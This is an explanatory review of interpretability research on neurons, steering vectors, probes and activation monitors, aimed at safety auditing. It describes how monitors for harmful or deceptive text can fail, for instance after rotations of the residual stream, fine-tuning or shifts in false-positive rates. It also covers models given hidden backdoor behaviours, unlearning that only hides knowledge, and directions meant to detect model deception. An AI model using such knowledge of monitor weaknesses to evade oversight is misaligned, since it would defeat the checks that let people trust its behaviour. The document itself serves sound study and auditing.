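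Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that many neurons are easier to interpret when researchers look at what they add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards "John". An automatically generated description of the texts that activate the neuron didn't mention the name.

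Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellows programme, used the Jacobian lens to translate neurons' outputs into words. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. A direction that means "John" at one layer should therefore mean much the same at another, which would help a monitor that reads several layers. But this doesn't show that a neuron keeps its meaning through a long conversation, where Lampinen and colleagues saw a direction's meaning reverse.

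Facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of these neurons represented related concepts. A monitor that watched only one of them could have the same problem as one that watched a single fragment of a split feature.

### How clean are neurons?

Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. (A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation.) A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures of jobs arise when a neuron's original job expands to include related ones. For example, a neuron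 that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on topics such as other voyages and steam engines. Someone trying to understand the model could reasonably group these topics together, but a monitor for the Titanic would have to ignore the weak activations to avoid false alarms on text about ferries.

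Cammarata disputes the claim that networks store unrelated concepts together when they run out of room. Smaller image models had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting in dictionaries, so using neurons doesn't settle how finely to divide a concept either. According to Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, Cammarata also reports that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. If so, an auditor could often use the neurons directly instead of a dictionary.

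*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this argument with measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, mostly unrelated to the neuron's subject. Telling harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject is much harder. The researchers also accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

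These numbers come from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. It measured how many neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining everything that contributes to one token therefore gets harder as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

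In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions the 92.2% figure. One expert in Goodfire's model processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it unchanged. When its neurons are included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, some of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens by type. These results don't test whether 90% of neuron poles have one main function, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately.

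If some neurons have several functions, researchers can describe each function separately. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides the texts that activate a neuron by subject and repeatedly revises the descriptions against the neuron's activations. On three open models, the revised descriptions matched the activations better than descriptions written in a single pass.

### Neurons as monitors, steering vectors and clues to unlearning

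In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons could detect harmful text without labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the words their outputs promoted. The chosen neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This matches what Smith and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders, so a developer who has labelled examples should still train a probe. Neurons could help in the first days of a new threat, before anyone has collected examples.

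Neurons did better at steering, where adding a neuron's output vector w changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The vector is already part of the model, which may help, since later layers have learned to process it. An auditor would still have to run the usual tests for side effects.

Shone and Dunlap also studied models that had been given hidden behaviours through further training, including backdoors triggered by a cue in the prompt. They compared each neuron in these models with the same neuron in the original. The further training mostly reused functions that the neurons already had, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour from the weights. A monitor based on neurons might therefore keep working after a model update better than one based on a newly trained dictionary, though Shone and Dunlap didn't test this directly.

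Shone and Dunlap then applied the comparison to unlearning, which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Developers usually check it with a test such as WMDP-cyber, a set of cybersecurity questions, and treat a lower score as success. Most of the methods they examined seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Shone and Dunlap compare the mechanism to a backdoor, since the hazardous subject in effect acts as a cue that makes the model fail to use facts it still has.

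Circuit breakers seem to have the same weakness. A model that has lost a fact can get the same low score as one that still stores it but suppresses it. To tell them apart, an auditor can switch off the neurons that changed most during unlearning and ask the questions again. If the right answers return, the knowledge was still there. Otherwise it may be gone, or the auditor may have missed some of the neurons that suppress it.

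## Why a steering vector's effect does not show what it represents

Researchers often argue that a direction, feature or neuron represents a concept by adding it to a model's activations and showing that the behaviour changes as expected. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this evidence is inconclusive because many different vectors can have the same effect. They conclude that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that the model's outputs don't uniquely determine a vector, even if its length is ignored. Their mathematical argument is sound if an extra condition is added, but their experiments support a weaker claim than the one they make.

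### The Jacobian and its null space

Venkatesh and Kurapath consider a researcher who can read and change a finished model's activations at one layer. The researcher adds a multiple of a vector v to the activation h and observes the logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. If the change is small, the new logits are approximately

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + α J v.

J is the Jacobian for a single prompt, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation. The Jacobian lens averages such tables over many texts. The null space of J is the set of changes v to the activation that leave every logit the same, so that Jv = 0.

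Suppose an activation has three numbers, the vocabulary has two tokens, and the rows of J are (1,0,1) and (0,1,1). Adding (1,0,0) raises the first logit by 1 and leaves the second alone. Adding (0,−1,1) changes the first logit by 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and the second by 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. The two vectors are at right angles, yet both produce the output change (1,0). Their difference, (−1,−1,1), is in the null space, and adding any multiple of it to (1,0,0) gives another vector with the same effect:

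| Multiple of (−1,−1,1) added | Steering vector | Change in the logits |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (2,1,−1) | (1,0) |
| 0 | (1,0,0) | (1,0) |
| 1 | (0,−1,1) | (1,0) |
| 2 | (−1,−2,2) | (1,0) |

If a researcher called (1,0,0) the politeness vector because of its effect, the other three would have an equal claim to the name.

The main proposition is that, within this approximation, every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents that point in other directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the model's functions are smooth almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that steering can affect the output at all. The last assumption means that J has rank at least 1. The rank, which is 2 in the example, is the number of independent ways the logits can respond. If an activation has d numbers, the null space's dimension is d minus the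 rank.

These assumptions don't guarantee that the null space contains anything except zero. Vocabularies usually have far more tokens than an activation has numbers, so J could have rank d, and then every change to the activation would affect some logit. The proof therefore also needs the rank to be below d. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect this in large models because the outputs respond strongly to relatively few directions. But a direction with a weak effect is still outside the null space. If most directions have small effects, v has many near-equivalents, and the differences between their effects could add up over a long answer.

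J also changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose its rows for a second prompt are (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). Then (1,0,0) still changes the logits by (1,0), but (0,−1,1) changes them by (0,−1), so the second prompt distinguishes the two vectors. Two vectors are fully equivalent only if their difference is in the null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that prompts share much of their null space. If they do, more data wouldn't help, but Venkatesh and Kurapath didn't compute the Jacobians to check.

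### Five traits on two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v at a middle layer as a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts. They then steered with v alone and with v plus a random vector at right angles to it, and used ready-made classifiers to score the trait in the answers. They measured the gap between the two average scores in standard deviations and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.

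With ten random vectors per trait, the gap averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. With 100 prompts in each condition, chance would produce an average gap of roughly 0.11, so the classifiers detected almost no difference. Results from other tests were less clear. With 50 random vectors, the average gap stayed below 0.2 for seven of the ten combinations of model and trait, but was between 0.24 and 0.29 for the other three. In one comparison across different kinds of prompts, the gap reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, and Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.

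They also compared v with a vector from principal component analysis. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, but their scores differed by only 0.19. This small gap is less surprising given that principal component analysis finds a line but doesn't determine which direction along it is positive. The gap would also be small if neither vector affected sentiment much, because it compares the vectors with each other and not with an unsteered model.

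The random vectors had a large effect on the logits. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. A vector in the null space would not have moved them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector moved the logits further, by 57.8. The ratio of 40.9 to 57.8 is 0.71. A null space isn't needed to explain this ratio, because replacing v removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects are equally large and at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives a ratio of 1/√2, which is also about 0.71. All five ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which roughly fits the same calculation because v moved its logits further than the random vectors did.

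To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions along which the activations varied noticeably. They found 57 to 63 such directions among Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 116 to 139 among Qwen's 2,048. They acknowledge that they did not show that the remaining space is the null space in their proposition. The two could be very different, because the output might change sharply along a direction in which activations never vary on ordinary text. Also, 200 activations can vary around their average in at most 199 directions, so the activations would have shown no variation across most of the space in any model of this size.

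A test that measures only politeness can't single out one steering vector as the politeness vector, even if every alternative changes the text in some other way. The politeness score is a single number, and adding a small steering vector v to the activations on one prompt changes it by approximately a weighted sum of the numbers in v. If v has 4,096 dimensions, it can vary in 4,095 independent directions without changing that sum, so many different vectors have the same effect on the score.

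### Rotating the residual stream

A vector's coordinates don't show what it represents either, because rotating the residual stream and the weights together leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this for a rotation matrix Q, writing each activation as a row x that becomes xQ:

new writing matrix = W Q, new reading matrix = Qᵀ W.

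The writing matrices include the embedding table, and the reading matrices include the one that computes the logits. Since QQᵀ leaves every vector unchanged, each reading matrix undoes the rotation before the layer does anything else. Every layer adds to the same vector, so the whole network has to use the same Q, as *ARO* (2026) points out.

In the toy example, a quarter turn moves the harmful activation from (3,1) to (−1,3) and the probe's direction from (3,−1) to (1,3), so the score stays at 8. But if the operator keeps the old direction, the score becomes 3 × (−1) − 3 = −6, and the probe misses the harmful text even though the model's outputs are unchanged.

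The symmetry depends on how the model normalises activations between layers. RMSNorm divides each activation by its length, up to a constant. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so it makes no difference whether the rotation or the division comes first. Many versions also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, which would break the symmetry, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these factors can be folded into the next matrix. With LayerNorm, the order does matter, because it first subtracts the average of the coordinates. Subtracting the average turns (3,1) into (1,−1), and a quarter turn then gives (1,1). Rotating first gives (−1,3), and subtracting the average then gives (−2,2), which points in another direction. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore move the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves the outputs the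 same, and then rotate.

RMSNorm also creates a real null direction. It discards the final activation's length, so stretching that activation doesn't change the logits. But the null direction is the one the activation already points in, which differs from text to text, so it can't serve as a general alternative to a steering vector.

Ashkboos and colleagues used the symmetry to compress models. They rotated each model so that the activations varied most along the first coordinates and least along the last, then deleted the last ones. Llama-2 70B kept 99% of its performance on standard tasks after losing up to a quarter of its parameters, so many directions matter little for such tasks. But if over 90% of directions had no effect, as the count from 200 prompts would imply, far more of them should be removable.

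The symmetry doesn't make the directions in one model interchangeable. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, and the rotated steering vector has exactly the same effect in the rotated model as the original vector had in the original model. So an auditor can still study a direction's effects and its relation to other directions.

### Probes that agree until the data change

Probes have a similar problem. Suppose the toy activations have a third coordinate that is zero in all the training examples. The directions (3,−1,0) and (3,−1,5) then give every training example the same score. On a new activation, (1,1,2), the first gives 2 and the second gives 12, so only the second flags the text at a threshold of 6. With 1,000 training examples and 4,096 coordinates, the probe's direction can vary along at least 3,096 dimensions without changing any training score. The fitting procedure still produces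 one direction, usually through a bias toward small coefficients, but this bias is not evidence about the model. Such differences in direction may be why the Gemini probes with different random seeds diverged on unfamiliar prompts.

A flexible probe can also learn the task itself instead of finding something the model has already worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 categories and kept it wherever the word appeared. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help predict random labels, so a probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

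| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network scores slightly higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it can memorise nearly any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 on the first).

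*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's score on a control task, which uses random labels, measures only what the probe can learn by itself. Activations contain information about which word is present, which may make the random labels easy to learn. The paper's probing method scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective of the methods tested, although another comparison had suggested the opposite. A control score is therefore most informative when researchers know what information the probe could be using.

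*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for one such shortcut. Its probes predict whether activations copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a task directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For a probe that detects weapons requests, the equivalent control would shuffle the labels within each scientific subject.

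### Information, use and misrepresentation

A selective probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but the model may not use that information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes reliably recovered linguistic properties that the models could not have used for their task. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation in philosophy and neuroscience, argues similarly that information stored in a readable form in one brain area does not affect behaviour unless it reaches other parts of the system.

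Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns a widely held philosophical view into tests for language models. On this view, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information for its task, and if they can be wrong about it. Harding tests for information by checking whether a probe succeeds on new examples.

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers change the activation so that probes become less certain about that property, while probes for other properties give the same answers. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, after "the man with the children", a model should strongly prefer "is" to "are". If it uses the information that the subject is singular, removing this information should make the two words about equally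 likely. A switch from "is" to "was" wouldn't show that the model had used the subject's number.

The test for misrepresentation starts with an error in the model's output. Suppose a model labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make the model label the sentence grammatical.

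Steering adds a signal from outside and may produce a behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally take, so successful steering isn't enough to show that the model normally uses that signal. To test whether a model uses a supposed deception direction, researchers would instead remove the signal along that direction when the model deceives on its own, without disturbing signals for fiction, refusal or the subject of the conversation. More honest answers would support the "deception" label, but gibberish would not. Researchers could then look for an honest statement that the model mistakenly treats as a lie, and check whether correcting the signal corrects the mistake.

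Harding accepts that no experiment can fully meet these standards. Researchers can't know exactly how the later layers extract the information, so Harding proposes training several plausible probes and requiring an intervention to work for all of them. Researchers also can't check every other property. Removing information is difficult too. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used repeated linear projections to remove a property at one layer, but probes sometimes recovered it at later layers, and the paper warns against reading the results as straightforwardly causal.

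Some philosophers think not all of these requirements are necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps similar conditions on information and use, but drops the requirement that a representation can be wrong and doesn't tie representation to a particular task. Under both accounts, a direction that a probe can read but the model doesn't use would still not count as a representation.

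Changing a model's activations can also provide evidence of what they represent. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment on a model that plays a board game. A probe had found where the activations recorded the colour of the tile on one square. When researchers changed the activations from black to white, the model's moves suited a board with a white tile there. This is much better evidence than the probe alone that the activations represent the tile's colour, because the proposed meaning predicts in detail how the moves changed.

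### What could narrow the choice

Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the limitation as "representational, not functional", and they don't claim that steering is ineffective. An operator who wants more polite answers to familiar requests can use any vector that produces them. The choice of vector matters when the requests change, because vectors that had the same effect on the old requests may have different effects on the new ones.

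Testing in more contexts can therefore also rule out candidates, as the second prompt did in the example. The erratic effects that Braun found across prompts are a nuisance for operators, but they give researchers more results on which two vectors can differ. Observing more layers also helps. The proposition assumes access to one layer, and two vectors that lead to the same logits may produce different activations at other layers. However, showing that two vectors differ doesn't show which of them, if either, represents the concept it is named after.

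Researchers can always get a unique vector by adding a rule, such as choosing the shortest one. In the three-dimensional example, the shortest vector that changes the logits by (1,0) is (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). But nothing about the model makes the shortest vector the one that represents politeness. A useful assumption must be a claim about the model or the data that could be true or false.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, prove uniqueness from assumptions of this kind. Their autoencoder learns from the difference between the activations on two texts, and each pair of texts may differ in several unknown concepts. The researchers assume that:

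- activations are a linear function of the concepts
- the directions of the changing concepts are linearly independent, so there can't be more of these concepts than dimensions
- the changes are varied enough to cover all combinations of these directions, and their sizes vary continuously
- for any two concepts, some pairs of texts change the first without the second, and others the second without the first

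If the autoencoder is also given the average number of concepts that change, and it reconstructs the differences perfectly, it recovers the true directions, except for their order and scale. Suppose one concept has the direction (1,0) and another has (1,1). The dictionary (1,0) and (0,1) could also reconstruct every difference, but it would need two active entries instead of one whenever the second concept changed by itself. A strict enough limit on the number of active entries therefore rules it out. The last assumption would fail if harm and chemical jargon always changed together.

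Joshi and colleagues compared the learned features with known labels on Gemma-2-2B, using a correlation that reaches 1 for a perfect match.

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope (an ordinary sparse autoencoder) | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
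| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method clearly helps on simple word pairs with correlated concepts, the case the theory was designed for. On refusal it is practically no better than the ordinary autoencoder, perhaps because real prompts about refusal don't meet the theory's assumptions. A vector can also become more useful for steering while the evidence about what it represents gets worse. Giving the autoencoder more entries than the theory allows made steering more accurate, even though the features matched the labels much less closely.

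### Do directions survive fine-tuning?

The evidence suggests that a model usually retains information about a concept after further training, but the direction that represents the concept often changes.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tests unchanged probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after twelve kinds of update. It measures each probe's AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Storing the weights with fewer bits lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases and left it below 0.70 in about one case in seven. Probes for private information had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe lookalikes.

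New probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, so the information was still there. Duan, the study's author, also repaired the old probes without new labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though a case counted as repaired if it regained only half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70.

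Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage from heavier training. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, using XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and safe lookalikes. The probes were then applied to two successors of each base model, a chat model and a reasoning model. The direction between the average activations for safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Directions for unrelated properties rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models.

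A direction can move this far without worsening the probe's performance if it moves partly into dimensions along which the prompts hardly vary. The old and new directions then rank the prompts almost identically, like the two directions in the toy example before the third coordinate changed. Neither the angle nor the probe's continued success shows that the representation has stayed the same. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts from OR-Bench that merely sound harmful, so part of the ability they retained was detecting alarming language.

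The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the stable probes in Duan's experiments also used XSTest. But probes can be unstable on XSTest too. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost 8 to 10 points of AUC on XSTest after a small amount of refusal training. The loss was substantially smaller when the probes used each activation's similarity to a shared set of reference activations instead of its raw coordinates. These similarities don't change if the activations and the references rotate together, so the approach directly addresses the rotation problem.

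*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tested 18 cases in which a developer made an ordinary update to the model but the probe stayed the same. The probe's ranking stayed good, with the AUC changing by at most 0.0058. But the false positive rate, which the researchers had set to 1%, at least doubled in ten cases and fell by at least half in another. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

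Steering vectors also transfer partially between related models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested this with vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. Vectors from an instruction-tuned or mathematical version of a base model gave the base model 28% to 74% of the improvement that its own vectors gave. The transferred vectors evidently still affect something relevant, but an operator can't assume they keep their full effect.

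### What an audit can certify

An auditor can certify that a steering vector has an effect under stated conditions. For example, an auditor might report that in one version of a model, adding the steering vector v at layer 16 with strengths from 0.5 to 2 raised the rate of deceptive answers from 5% to 40% on 500 new prompts, and that random vectors of the same length did not. If removing the signal along v also made the model more honest in cases where it would otherwise have deceived, the auditor could add that the model uses information along this direction in those cases. Another auditor could check each part of this statement.

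No such result can prove that the direction represents deception itself. Another direction might pass the same tests, and this one might track something that accompanied deception in all of them, such as role-play or an attempt to persuade. This limits what a developer can claim. Saying "the deception direction was inactive" suggests that the model wasn't deceiving anyone. The evidence can support a weaker claim, such as "this probe, which caught 90% of deceptive answers about finance, did not flag the conversation". That wording also makes clear that the probe may perform differently on a conversation about medicine.

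To find where a label might fail, an auditor can compute several vectors or probes for the same concept using different examples and methods, keep all those that pass the existing tests, and run them on new kinds of text. The auditor should first read the texts on which they disagree, because at least one of them must be wrong there. Agreement is less informative if they were all built from the same examples, since they may all confuse deception with role-play. Some of the examples should therefore come from people who did not help build the original vector.
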